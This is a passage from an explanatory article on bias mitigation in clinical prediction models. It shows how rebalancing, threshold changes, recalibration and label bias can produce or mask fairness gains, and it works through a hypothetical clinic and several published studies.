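For the opioid study, the clinic's formula can be used to estimate roughly how much of the gap prevalence could explain. Race was among the inputs, the AUROC was about 0.68 for both Black and White patients, and the dropout rates were 60% and 53%. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.68 would correspond to means 0.66 standard deviations apart. A calibrated model would then have cut-offs 0.43 standard deviations apart for the two groups. This can produce a false-positive-rate gap of at most 17 points at any risk cut-off, compared with the 27 points reported. The seven-point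 prevalence difference could therefore account for more than half of the gap, even if the model's only fault were weak predictions. The remaining ten points might arise because the model relied on race more than the data justified, or because Black and White patients differed in other risk factors for dropping out, as in the second clinic. These two explanations can't be told apart from the published rates.

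## How rebalancing and threshold changes can pass for bias mitigation

Classification software usually flags a patient when the predicted risk is above 50%. This default suits the invented clinic badly, because only 8.4% of its patients have the disease and few have a predicted risk that high. By the log-odds formula, a patient in group A reaches 50% at a score of 2.10 and a patient in group B at 2.95. Sensitivity is then 46% in A and 17% in B, a gap of 29 points, although the model ranks patients equally well in both groups.

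### One clinic, four sets of weights

Suppose the researchers try to close this gap by weighting the training data in one of three ways. Class weighting ignores group and gives diseased patients the same total weight as healthy ones. Reweighing gives both groups the same weighted prevalence, 8.4%. Group-label balancing gives each of the four combinations of group and label a quarter of the total weight, so weighted prevalence is 50% in both groups. Resampling to the same proportions has the same effect on average.

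The calculation assumes that the model learns the true risk in whatever weighted data it receives and that it can infer each patient's group. The weights then change only the logit of prevalence in the log-odds formula. This raises or lowers all of a group's risks together, without changing the order of patients within the group.

| Training | Sensitivity: A / B | False positive rate: A / B | Cases found (of 840) | False positives | Cut-offs on the standard model that flag the same patients: A / B |
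|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46% / 17% | 1.8% / 0.2% | 375 | 132 | 50% / 50% |
| Class weighting | 86% / 60% | 18% / 4% | 715 | 1,396 | 8.4% / 8.4% |
| Reweighing | 42% / 42% | 1.4% / 1.4% | 355 | 129 | 55% / 18% |
| Group-label balancing | 84% / 84% | 16% / 16% | 707 | 1,453 | 10% / 2% |

AUROC within each group is 0.92 in every row. The researchers could get all four results from the standard model by choosing different cut-offs, without retraining. Yet a paper that used the top row as its baseline and the bottom row as its final result could report that sensitivity in group B rose from 17% to 84% and that a 29-point gap disappeared.

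Class weighting narrows the sensitivity gap only from 29 points to 27, and it widens the false-positive-rate gap from under 2 points to 14. But the ratio of group B's sensitivity to group A's rises from 0.37 to 0.69, so a study that reported ratios would credit class weighting with a large gain. Some studies do use ratios. Afrose, Song and colleagues, for example, treat two groups as fairly served if the higher value is less than 1.25 times the lower. The clinic can pass that test with the standard model by lowering the cut-off for everyone to 2%. Sensitivity is then 97% in A and 84% in B, a ratio of 1.15, and the model produces about 3,470 false positives.

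Reweighing closes the gap but finds 20 fewer cases than standard training, because it finds 10 more in group B and 30 fewer in group A. *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* argues that most people would not consider a smaller gap fair if the model identified fewer true cases overall. The AUROC for all patients also falls from 0.928 to 0.921, because the predicted risks no longer reflect that patients in group A are more likely to be ill.

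If the model can't infer the group, standard training gives a sensitivity of 42% in both groups, reweighing changes nothing, and class weighting raises both to 84%. The same technique could therefore produce a large reported gain in one dataset and none in another only because the datasets differ in how well their features predict the group.

The assumption of an ideal fit also fails on real training data. Group-label balancing gives each of the 40 diseased patients in group B a weight of 62.5, which is 180 times the weight of a healthy patient in group A. A flexible model may memorise those 40 patients, while a simple model that had fitted group B poorly in order to fit group A might improve. Weighting can therefore raise or lower ranking performance, so a study has to measure that performance within each group.

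### The comparisons that isolate a technique

If rebalancing and cut-offs can do this much, comparing a new technique only with standard training at the default cut-off says little about the technique. The clinic suggests a sequence in which each step adds one thing:

1. Standard training at the default cut-off (46% and 17% in the clinic).
2. The same model with one cut-off tuned on validation data (86% and 60%).
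3. Class weighting (86% and 60%).
4. Group-label balancing, or separate cut-offs for each group on the standard model (84% and 84%).
5. The technique under study.

Only the change from step 4 to step 5 is due to the technique. The clinic's model has no gap left by step 4, so a technique could show a benefit only by improving how the model ranks patients within a group. Comparing the models at the same false positive rate, or with the same number of flagged patients, prevents a further change of cut-off from affecting the result of the last step.

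Steps 2 and 3 give exactly the same result here if the researchers tune the cut-off by Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. For an ideal model, the cut-off that maximizes J is the overall prevalence, which is also the cut-off that class weighting implies. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026), which proposes a new training penalty, selects its cut-offs this way on validation data. When steps 2 and 3 give different results in a real study, the weights have changed how well the model fits.

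Tuning the cut-off can change a model's sensitivity a great deal. The intensive-care model that Röösli and colleagues tested caught only 26% of deaths at the default cut-off. *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022) reports a sensitivity of 61% with a tuned cut-off, for a model that predicted the same outcome from the same hospital's records with the same AUROC.

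Some studies rebalance their data but have no comparison model without rebalancing. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* describes one such study, of knee osteoarthritis, which discarded patients to balance its data. In many other studies, rebalancing is itself the mitigation technique. Of the ten studies in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* that changed the data before training, nine resampled or reweighed patients. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, a scoping review, lists a typical gain from reweighing under "effectiveness", where the sensitivity difference for postpartum depression went from −0.19 to 0.02. Rebalancing or a threshold change can produce a change of that kind without any improvement in recognising the disease.

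### Class rebalancing on clinical data

The claim that class rebalancing does not change how models rank patients has good empirical support. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained various risk models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They invited the developers of several published models to take part and change nothing except the class balance of the training data. Each model had three rebalanced versions, with the classes brought to a 1:1 ratio by duplicating diseased patients, discarding healthy patients, or adding synthetic diseased patients interpolated between real ones.

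AUROC fell by 0.002, 0.004 and 0.01 respectively, and the 0.004 drop was not statistically significant. Calibration got clearly worse. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, rose by 0.029 to 0.080. The log-odds formula predicts this, since class weighting in the clinic turns a true risk of 8.4% into a predicted risk of 50%. Andersen and colleagues also point out that moving the cut-off on a well-calibrated model can often raise sensitivity by the same amount. They did not compare patient groups, so their results apply to class weighting and not to methods that treat groups differently.

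### Copying one group's cases

The double prioritised correction of Afrose and colleagues treats groups differently. To build a model for Black patients, for example, they add up to 19 copies of each Black patient who died to the training data, train a model at every level of copying, and keep the one that performs best on validation data. They use this model only for Black patients. They tested the method on predicting hospital deaths, deterioration in intensive care, and survival after breast and lung cancer. It raised sensitivity for under-represented groups by up to 38%.

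Under the clinic's assumptions, adding 19 extra copies of each diseased patient in group B would raise B's sensitivity at the 50% cut-off from 17% to 71% and its false positive rate from 0.2% to 7%, with no change in AUROC. Several of the published results look like such a shift. Ordinary class weighting performed almost identically to the original model, as expected when researchers tune the cut-off for both models afterwards. Putting extra weight on one group's deaths worked about as well as copying them. For Asian patients with breast cancer, it raised sensitivity from 0.62 to 0.80. For patients under 30, balanced accuracy fell after the correction because the model wrongly flagged more survivors.

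Afrose and colleagues also tried a separate cut-off for each group on the original model and concluded that cut-offs alone were not enough. The small groups did worse, probably because a cut-off chosen on so few validation patients fits them too closely. This is a practical objection to step 4. But they chose the cut-offs to balance precision and sensitivity, not to match the corrected model's false positive rate. A lower cut-off might have found as many of the deaths as the corrected model did.

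Afrose and colleagues take a further result as evidence that groups need specialised models. For Asian patients with breast cancer, the model with copied Asian deaths had a sensitivity of 0.78, compared with 0.55 and 0.58 for the models with copied Black and Hispanic deaths and 0.62 for the original. A shift in predicted risks could also produce this result. Copying one group's deaths raises that group's predicted risks, and if the cut-off tuned for the whole population then rises, sensitivity drops for everyone else. Comparing AUROC within each group before and after copying would help to distinguish the two explanations. The method's stated scope is also narrow, because they assume that label noise is the same in all groups and that unequal representation is the only bias to correct.

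### The opioid study's weights

In the opioid study by Wang and colleagues, 54% of treatment episodes ended in dropout, so class imbalance is slight and steps 2 and 3 would change little. The study's three techniques can serve as controls for one another. Separate cut-offs improved fairness markedly in most experiments but worked less well for the neural network. For the gradient-boosted model, training under fairness constraints, the most elaborate technique, left a false-positive-rate gap of about 4 points between Black and White patients, compared with 3 for reweighing and 1 for separate cut-offs. Simple weights or cut-offs could therefore have produced all of the reduction in the gap seen with the constraints.

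The weights were also close to 1. Based on the published counts, reweighing gives Black patients a weight of 0.90 if they dropped out and 1.15 if they didn't. For White patients, the weights are 1.02 and 0.98. If the model fits ideally and uses a 50% cut-off, this is equivalent to raising the cut-off to 56% for Black patients and lowering it to 49% for White patients. A seven-point difference in cut-offs would then account for a 24-point reduction in the gap. Normally distributed scores would allow a reduction of only 17 points, so the real scores are probably bunched more tightly around the cut-off, or the weights also changed the fit.

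Reweighing had a less clear effect on differences between age groups. Wang and colleagues say that it reduced the gap in false-positive rates between patients over 55 and younger ones. In their figures, the gap shrank for two of the four models but grew from 5.3 to 7.5 points for the gradient-boosted model and from 4.4 to 7.4 for the neural network.

### Two variants with identical scores

*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of the cut-off separately for rare chest X-ray findings, where a model may rank images acceptably and still miss most positive cases. It compares standard training, two ways of adjusting for rare findings, a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group, and a method that weights images by finding and patient group. All of these use cut-offs tuned for the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. A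 final variant keeps the group-weighted model's scores but gives each rare finding a new cut-off, chosen to maximize sensitivity in the worst-off group while keeping precision above 5%.

On VinDr-CXR, a dataset with 1,500 test images, the new cut-offs reduced the share of rare positives missed from 47% to 27%. The share fell from 51% to 16% in the worst-off sex group and from 63% to 13% in the worst-off age group. Since the scores were identical, the cut-offs alone produced these gains. They also raised the number of rare findings flagged per 100 images from 4.9 to 38.9. A stricter precision floor of 10% roughly halved the number of flags, with only 31% of rare positives missed.

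These figures are based on 56 rare positives in total, and many images lack the patient's sex or age. The larger MIMIC-CXR dataset has 2,889 rare positives among 78,946 test images. The new cut-offs reduced the share of rare positives missed in that dataset from 87% to 74% and raised the number of flags from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 images.

The larger dataset also allows a fairer test of the group weights. When all the models used the same rule for choosing cut-offs, standard training missed 77%, the group-weighted model 74%, and the two methods that adjust only for rare findings 73%. So weighting by group had no visible advantage over adjusting only for rare findings. On VinDr-CXR it did have an advantage, even when every model used F1 cut-offs, but there were so few positives that the result needs repeating.

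### Gaps that close because every group does worse

The difference in sensitivity between groups must shrink as sensitivity approaches zero in every group. If the clinic raises its cut-off from 50% to 90%, sensitivity falls to 12% in group A and 2% in group B. The gap shrinks from 29 points to 10, and the model detects 93 of the 840 cases. Al Noman and colleagues' reweighted model had very low false positive rates and low sensitivity, which shows how a mitigation technique can move real predictions in this direction.

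*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) uses the philosophers' term "leveling down" for making the better-off group worse off instead of helping the other group, and adds that in practice both groups often end up worse off. *OxEnsemble* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues in which methods that optimised for parity between groups reduced performance for every group. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 methods, mostly on financial and social data. Fairness improved significantly in 46% of the scenarios, while both fairness and predictive performance declined in 25%.

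Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, evaluate mitigation methods with a no-harm criterion, which requires that no group do worse than it does under well-tuned standard training. They sort each mitigated model by whether it helps both groups, trades one off against the other, harms both, or widens the gap. A tally of their test results shows that 39 of the 90 pairings of a method with a dataset harmed both groups, counting even very small losses.

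Their results on HAM10000, a set of skin images, show how badly a fairness measure can mislead. The model looks for malignancy, and the groups are younger and older patients. In the equalised-odds scores below, 100 is the maximum and means there is no gap between the groups.

| Method | Overall AUROC | AUROC, worse-off group | Equalised-odds score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.884 | 0.847 | 86.8 |
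| Bias Mimicking (a sampling scheme) | 0.895 | 0.865 | 85.7 |
| MCDP (a fairness penalty) | 0.830 | 0.803 | 99.5 |

MCDP has the best equalised-odds score and the worst ranking performance. It also flagged almost equal shares of younger and older patients. When two groups have the same sensitivity and false positive rate, the difference in the share flagged equals the prevalence difference times (sensitivity − false positive rate). Malignancy is probably much more common in one age group, since the standard model flagged the two groups at rates 18.5 percentage points apart. If so, MCDP's sensitivity can barely exceed its false positive rate, most likely because it flagged almost nobody or almost everybody.

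### Benchmarks against tuned standard training

Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models to compare 11 algorithms, including standard training and simple resampling, on ten medical imaging datasets. No mitigation method was significantly better than standard training, either on data like the training data or on images from other sources. Their main measure was AUROC, which threshold changes do not affect, so this result would be expected if much of the gain reported in other studies came from such changes.

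They also found that the rule for choosing among trained models considerably affected results for the worst-off group. A researcher can choose the model with the best overall performance, the one with the best result for the worst-off group, or the one closest to the best result seen for each group. If a study chooses its baseline by overall performance and its mitigated model by fairness, the difference in rules can itself produce a gain. Every step in the sequence of comparisons above therefore needs the same selection rule and amount of tuning.

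Tan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 after searching training settings more thoroughly. Most of the specialised methods did not reliably beat tuned standard training, and the choice of optimiser, learning rate and pretrained weights affected fairness as well as accuracy. But only two of their seven datasets are clinical, both containing skin images. The others show faces, people and birds.

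The clinical results are more favourable to mitigation than the overall conclusion. On both skin datasets, Bias Mimicking and FSCL, which trains the model to represent images with the same label similarly across groups, had a higher AUROC than standard training, both overall and in the worse-off group, and a smaller AUROC gap. The improvements are about 0.01 to 0.02. A change of cut-off can't explain them, so they are better evidence of mitigation than a much larger change in sensitivity would be. Random image augmentation, which Tan and colleagues recommend trying first, raised overall AUROC on both datasets but widened the gap on HAM10000.

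### Recalibrating to a common prevalence

The strongest published demonstration of what a shift in risks can do uses non-demographic groups. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) studied models that detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, which is visible in the image, so a model can learn to look for the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Kina and Petersen approach this as a calibration problem. Patients with and without drains have very different rates of pneumothorax, and standard training builds each group's rate into the model's predictions.

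In the training sets, 75% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain and 75% of the others did not. The images came from two public collections, CheXpert and SIIM-ACR. Identifying drains in CheXpert required training a separate model, and only images with confident predictions were kept. Each test set had 100 images, balanced across the four combinations of drain and disease. AUROC was measured separately on aligned images, where drain and pneumothorax are both present or both absent, and on misaligned images, where only one is present.

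One of their remedies acts during training. It penalises differences between the groups' average scores, separately among diseased and healthy patients. The other leaves the trained model alone and recalibrates each group's risks to a common prevalence. If r is the predicted risk, π_g the group's prevalence and π* the common one, the adjusted risk is

f(r) = (π*/π_g) r / [(π*/π_g) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g)) (1 − r)]

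The choice of π* doesn't affect the ranking of patients. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a calibration curve for each group on validation data, weighting the data so that both classes counted equally.

On CheXpert, a standard image network had an AUROC of 0.995 on aligned images and 0.23 on misaligned ones, far worse than guessing. After recalibration, both figures were 0.73. The clinic's formula predicts a similar pattern: a model with an AUROC of 0.73 within each group, trained on data with this correlation, should score 0.99 on aligned images and 0.12 on misaligned ones. Kina and Petersen conclude that the network already had the diagnostic information before recalibration and that its final classification layer was the main problem.

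With 100 test images, each AUROC is based on about 25 patients with pneumothorax and 25 without, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.07. The increase from 0.23 is far too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences between competing methods could be. Recalibration can also overshoot and reverse the gap. With MedImageInsight, a large pretrained image model, it lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.73 on aligned images and raised it from 0.64 to 0.89 on misaligned images.

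The method requires each patient's group at prediction time, so a hospital would need a reliable way to record or detect drains. The adjustment makes clinical sense for drains because a patient who has one has usually been diagnosed already, and a useful model must find cases among patients without one.

Kina and Petersen suggest that the same kind of calibration may be a better goal for algorithmic fairness in general. It removes the conflict between calibration and equal error rates by calibrating every group to an imaginary population in which prevalence is equal. In the clinic, recalibrating both groups to 8.4% gives equal sensitivities, as reweighing does, but it also turns a 10% risk in group B into a reported 33%. That would mislead a doctor and patient if 2% of group B really have the disease, but if doctors have missed many of group B's cases, the original 10% was too low.

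## Sources of bias that patient counts do not show

The calculations so far have assumed that the clinic's diagnoses are correct. Suppose instead that 200 of group B's 2,000 patients have the disease, the same 10% as in group A, but doctors diagnosed only 40 of them and missed the other 160. The missed patients have an atypical form of the disease, which leaves the usual test score normal but raises the score on a second test by two standard deviations. The clinic's recorded counts would be the same as if every diagnosis were correct.

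Researchers who saw the recorded 2% might well try group-label balancing. The table shows its effect on group B at the 50% cut-off, for an ideally fitted model that can infer each patient's group. The last column covers a version in which doctors missed 160 ordinary cases at random.

| Group B | All diagnoses correct | 160 atypical cases missed | 160 random cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 40 | 40 | 40 |
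| True cases | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Sensitivity against the records, standard training | 17% | 18% | 0% |
| Sensitivity against the records, after balancing | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| True sensitivity after balancing | 84% | 25% | 84% |
| True cases found after balancing | 34 | 50 | 168 |

If the diagnoses are correct, balancing raises the number of cases the model finds from 7 to 34 out of 40. If doctors missed the atypical cases, balancing would reinforce their error, but the published results would look almost the same. The reported gap would close, with sensitivity at 84% in both groups and a measured false positive rate of 16%, yet the model would miss three quarters of the group B patients who have the disease. It would flag only 10% of the patients whom the doctors missed, compared with 16% of healthy patients, because it learned from the training labels that a raised second test is a sign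 of health.

If doctors instead miss cases at random, the 40 recorded cases are typical of all 200. Standard training then flags nobody in group B, because no recorded risk there can exceed 20%, and balancing corrects this completely. How much balancing helps therefore depends on which patients the doctors missed, which patient counts do not show.

### Which part of the data each source changes

Let A be the patient's group, Z whether the patient really has the disease, X the patient's data and Y the recorded diagnosis. Their joint distribution is a product of four factors:

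P(A, Z, X, Y) = P(A) × P(Z | A) × P(X | Z, A) × P(Y | X, Z, A)

In order, these factors describe the group sizes, the true prevalence in each group, what patients' data look like with and without the disease, and how patients are assigned labels. Counting patients by group and label gives only P(A, Y). The sources of bias that these counts miss act on different factors.

- Label bias changes the last factor, so that recorded diagnoses are wrong more often, or in a different direction, in one group. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, distinguish it from label noise, which has no systematic connection to the group. One of their examples is annotators who outline skin lesions too loosely or too tightly when the contrast with the surrounding skin is low, which ties the errors to skin tone.
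- A presentation difference changes the third factor. If one group usually reaches hospital later, the same disease will look more advanced in its scans.
- Differences in image acquisition also change the third factor, but through the equipment. Two hospitals with scanners from different manufacturers produce different images of the same condition.
- Differences in case mix mean that the groups differ in age, severity or other illnesses. They can change both the second and the third factor. If the women in a chest X-ray dataset are older than the men, more of them will have age-related disease, and their images will also show more signs of ageing.
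- Proxies are inputs that reveal the group, so they concern P(A | X), which follows from the other factors. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, found that a model could predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays with an AUROC of up to 0.99, but from photographs of the retina with only 0.64.
- Selection into the dataset can distort every factor, because researchers see only the distribution among selected patients. A dataset of skin biopsies, for example, leaves out people who never got to see a dermatologist.
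- Uneven missing data changes which parts of X the record contains. If doctors order a blood test less often for uninsured patients, a model has less information about them, and the missing result is itself a clue to their insurance status.

Label bias, case mix or selection could each produce the rates of 10% and 2% that the clinic recorded. Two datasets with identical patient counts can also differ greatly in how patients present, how the data were acquired, which proxies were used and which data are missing.

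### Three mechanisms and no universal remedy

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, classify biases in medical images by their causes. They divide an image into features caused by the disease, X_Z, and features that reveal the group, X_A. A dataset is unbiased in their sense if the group features add nothing to a prediction that already uses the disease features:

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

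This condition can break when there is a causal link from the group to the disease (a prevalence disparity), to the disease's appearance (a presentation disparity), or to the labelling (an annotation disparity). The first two disparities resemble the label shift and presentation shift of Pfohl and colleagues. The third requires treating the true disease and the recorded label as separate variables. Selection can create any of these links even when the group has no direct effect.

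Each link may be something a model should use or something it should ignore, and Jones and colleagues give a clinical example of both.

| Disparity | Example of a link to keep | Example of a link to remove | Remedy when the link should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Racial groups have unequal access to skin clinics, which distorts how common disease appears in each | Collect more data, rebalance, or keep group information out of the model |
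| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs | Regional referral rules send patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease | No general method other than collecting better data |
| Annotation | Doctors consider age when they distinguish osteoporosis from similar conditions | A language model extracts labels less accurately from reports in one language | Relabel consistently, or make strong assumptions about the errors |

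The two examples in each row have the same causal structure, so analyzing the data alone cannot tell them apart. Somebody has to judge whether the link will, and should, still hold where hospitals use the model. If it should, standard training is probably the right choice, perhaps with the group as an input. Forcing an Alzheimer's model to ignore age, for example, would only make its predictions worse.

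Their argument that no mitigation method suits every mechanism follows from this. A mitigation method changes how a model uses the link between group and label, so it depends on an assumption about which links will hold in practice. For any dataset, one can construct two causal accounts that fit the data equally well but call for opposite treatment, such as the two accounts of group B's recorded 2%.

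The argument proves that assumptions are unavoidable, but not that they are always hard to defend. For example, few people would dispute the assumption about age and Alzheimer's disease. Real datasets are harder because they can contain several links at once, and Jones and colleagues knew of no image-analysis method that could preserve some links while removing others.

### Removing patients and flipping labels

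Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, deliberately added different faults to seven datasets, two of them medical, to measure how much each fault matters. They took one image per patient from the NIH chest X-ray collection and trained a model to recognise 14 chest conditions, comparing men with women. They also trained a model on Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,577 photographs from two dermatology atlases, to distinguish tumours from other skin conditions, comparing lighter with very dark skin.

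They added each fault only to the training and validation data. For under-representation, they kept a random fraction r of the disadvantaged group and discarded the rest, so the under-representation factor is u = 1 − r. For label bias, they changed a random fraction f of that group's positive labels to negative:

f = Pr(new label negative | original label positive, disadvantaged group)

Both u and f took the values 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The test data kept all their patients and original labels. Every result is an average of ten training runs. The table gives sensitivities and the gaps between them, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

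| Change to the disadvantaged group's training data | Chest X-rays: men / women | Gap | Skin: lighter / very dark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.70 / 0.61 | 0.09 |
| 20% of patients removed | 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.68 / 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 80% removed | 0.45 / 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.11 |
| All removed | 0.45 / 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 20% of positive labels flipped | 0.49 / 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.70 / 0.53 | 0.16 |
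| 80% flipped | 0.59 / 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.69 / 0.48 | 0.21 |
| All flipped | 0.52 / 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.28 |

Mislabelling a fifth of the positive cases among women's chest X-rays widened the gap between men and women more than leaving women out of training did. A model trained only on men still worked fairly well on women, presumably because most of these conditions look similar in both. Group imbalance, which studies most often try to correct, mattered much less here than label errors, which patient counts don't show.

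Like the random misses in the thought experiment, flipping 20% of women's positive labels at random multiplies every woman's recorded risk by 0.8 and leaves the ranking of women unchanged, at least for an ideal model. Much of the resulting gap could therefore be a shift in operating point, which separate cut-offs for women and men might reverse. Ceccon and colleagues did not test this for the medical data. Missed diagnoses in real hospitals probably aren't random, and they could cause errors that changing the cut-offs would not fix.

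Ceccon and colleagues also conclude that, when labels are slightly biased, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training may be better for that group. Their medical results support this only weakly. For chest X-rays, the gap was 0.06 with no women in the training data and 0.09 with 20% of women's positive labels flipped, but sensitivity for women was no higher when they were left out (0.39 against 0.40). For skin images with 20% of labels flipped, leaving out patients with very dark skin narrowed the gap by 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.08. They warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion, and suggest that scarce, well-labelled data from such groups may be more useful for testing models than for training them.

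The faults in these experiments are artificial, and the test data are "unbiased" only in that they are a random sample of the original dataset, so they still contain any errors that dataset had. This matters for the NIH images, whose labels were extracted automatically from radiology reports, because researchers disagree about how much labelling errors explain the gaps found in chest X-ray models.

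### Why proxies and cut-offs change the damage

Flipping every positive label in one group left the chest X-ray model with a sensitivity of 3% for women, while the skin model still found 42% of tumours in very dark skin. One likely reason is that sex is easier to predict from chest X-rays than skin type is from skin images. A separate classifier predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.89 for skin type. If a model can identify the mislabelled group, it can learn a separate, wrong rule for that group. Otherwise it has to use one rule for everyone, and the other group's correct labels keep that rule roughly right.

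Experiments by Jones and Glocker support this explanation. They mislabelled 25% of one group's positive cases in each of eleven pairings of an image dataset with a patient characteristic. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any pairing where the AUROC for predicting the group was below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy losses were larger where this AUROC was higher, and they occurred mainly in the mislabelled group.

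The labels used to choose the cut-off can matter even more than those used for training. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied about 192,000 mammograms, which they had balanced so that half showed dense breast tissue. They grouped the mammograms by scanner manufacturer, and a model could tell the three manufacturers apart perfectly. For one manufacturer at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as non-dense. They then chose the cut-off that gave a 10% false positive rate on validation data, using either the correct or the altered labels, and measured performance against the correct labels.

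When the errors affected Fujifilm, which supplied under 3% of the images, sensitivity for its images fell from 92% to 75% with correct validation labels and to 73% with altered ones. When they affected Hologic, which supplied 89%, sensitivity for its images fell from 92% to 90% with correct validation labels, but to 52% with altered ones.

The collapse occurs because the altered Hologic images make up about 19% of all images labelled non-dense. They actually show dense tissue, so the model gives them high scores, and flagging them counts as a false positive. Keeping the apparent false-positive rate at 10% requires raising the cut-off until it excludes about half of these images, which also excludes about half of the correctly labelled dense images. Neither balancing the classes before adding the errors nor drawing class-balanced batches during training prevented this.

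Their results before relabelling also show a gap that prevalence can't explain. About half of each manufacturer's images showed dense tissue, and sensitivity was 91% to 92% for all three. But the false positive rate was 17% for GE, 10% for Hologic and 7% for Fujifilm. Case mix accounts for part of this, because fewer of GE's non-dense images came from the least dense category, which is the easiest to classify. But if the model never wrongly classified an image from that category as dense, the false positive rates for the remaining non-dense images would still be about 18%, 13% and 8%. Differences in the images themselves are a plausible cause of the rest.

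### Three measures for detecting bias

Researchers rarely have a dataset with correct labels to compare against. Ceccon and colleagues therefore propose three measures that need only the dataset under study, and call the combination a Data Bias Profile. Here, a is the advantaged group and d is the disadvantaged group.

- Representation difference measures group imbalance: RD = Pr(a) − Pr(d).
- Separation difference is meant to detect label bias: SD = (ΔxAUC + ΔwAUC) / 2.
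- sAUC measures proxy strength. It is the AUROC of a classifier that predicts the group from the other inputs.

The two parts of the separation difference both come from an ordinary model of the disease. Write xAUC(a, d) for the probability that a random positive patient from group a scores higher than a random negative patient from group d. Then

ΔxAUC = xAUC(a, d) − xAUC(d, a)

ΔwAUC = AUROC within a − AUROC within d

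Label bias should make the disadvantaged group's positive and negative patients harder to separate. When Ceccon and colleagues added one fault at a time, each measure responded mainly to the fault it was meant to detect. The exception was a dataset on criminal reoffending, where the separation difference hardly rose as they flipped more labels.

These tests did not include a dataset with accurate labels and a growing prevalence difference, which is the case that matters most here. With a calibrated model, the original clinic has a separation difference of 0.09 even though all its diagnoses are correct. AUROC is the same within both groups, so the whole difference comes from ΔxAUC. It arises because the model gives higher risks to everyone in group A. The separation difference is also about 0.09 in the version where the missed cases are atypical, and rises to about 0.13 only in the version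 where cases are missed at random, the type of error that Ceccon and colleagues simulated. A high value can therefore reflect a prevalence difference alone, and systematic underdiagnosis may not raise it.

The representation difference is the same measure as Amazon's "Class Imbalance", and its value is the same in every version of the clinic. Of the three measures, sAUC adds the most information beyond patient counts.

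Parikh and colleagues more directly audit the labels used to train models that outline structures in images. They train a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest, and look for pixels where it confidently disagrees with the annotator. They then compare groups to see where these disagreements are concentrated and whether annotators drew one group's outlines too large or too small. They acknowledge that the disagreements may also reflect the model's systematic errors. In the thought experiment, a model trained on the doctors' diagnoses would confidently agree that the atypical patients were healthy.

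Ceccon and colleagues' case study on when interventions help compares two census datasets, one for predicting income, grouped by marital status, and one for predicting employment, grouped by race. The income data had a high separation difference and very strong proxies (sAUC 0.99), while the employment data were low on both (sAUC 0.68). The researchers predicted that removing proxies would help only for income, then deleted from each dataset the input most correlated with the group. The gaps in sensitivity and in the share predicted positive shrank greatly for income and hardly changed for employment.

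Two datasets, neither of them clinical, can illustrate the profile but not validate it. In a hospital, the input most closely correlated with age or sex may also be medically important. The profile has no thresholds for excessive bias and covers only two groups at a time. Ceccon and colleagues also say that it may be impossible to distinguish faulty data from accurate data in which the groups differ.

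### Brain images with a known bias

Synthetic data avoid that problem because the researchers decide what is true. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023) used the SimBA tool to make 2,002 three-dimensional brain images by deforming a standard brain. About half had a "disease", a small change of shape in one region. The researchers assigned 70% of the diseased images and 30% of the others to a marked group, whose images could have a second change of shape elsewhere.

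The dataset has three versions with the same simulated people. In one, the marked group has no visible marker. In another, the marker is next to the diseased region, and in the third, it is on the opposite side of the brain. The counts by group and disease are identical in all three. The table gives sensitivity in the marked and unmarked groups for two of the versions.

| Training | No visible marker: marked / unmarked | Marker near the disease: marked / unmarked |
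|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85% / 86% | 94% / 74% |
| Reweighing | 85% / 86% | 84% / 85% |
| Unlearning the marker | 80% / 81% | 93% / 81% |
| A separate model for each group | 93% / 71% | 93% / 72% |

With standard training, the same patient counts produced no real gap when the images did not reveal the group and a 20-point gap when they did. Stanley and colleagues describe this as shortcut learning, in which the model uses the marker as a substitute for the disease. A calibrated model would also do this. Disease prevalence is 70% in the marked group and 30% in the unmarked group, and the model's accuracy without a marker was 85%. With these figures, the clinic's formula predicts a sensitivity of 93% and a false positive rate of 27% in the marked group, compared with 73% and 7.5% in the unmarked group. The observed false positive rates were 27% and 8%.

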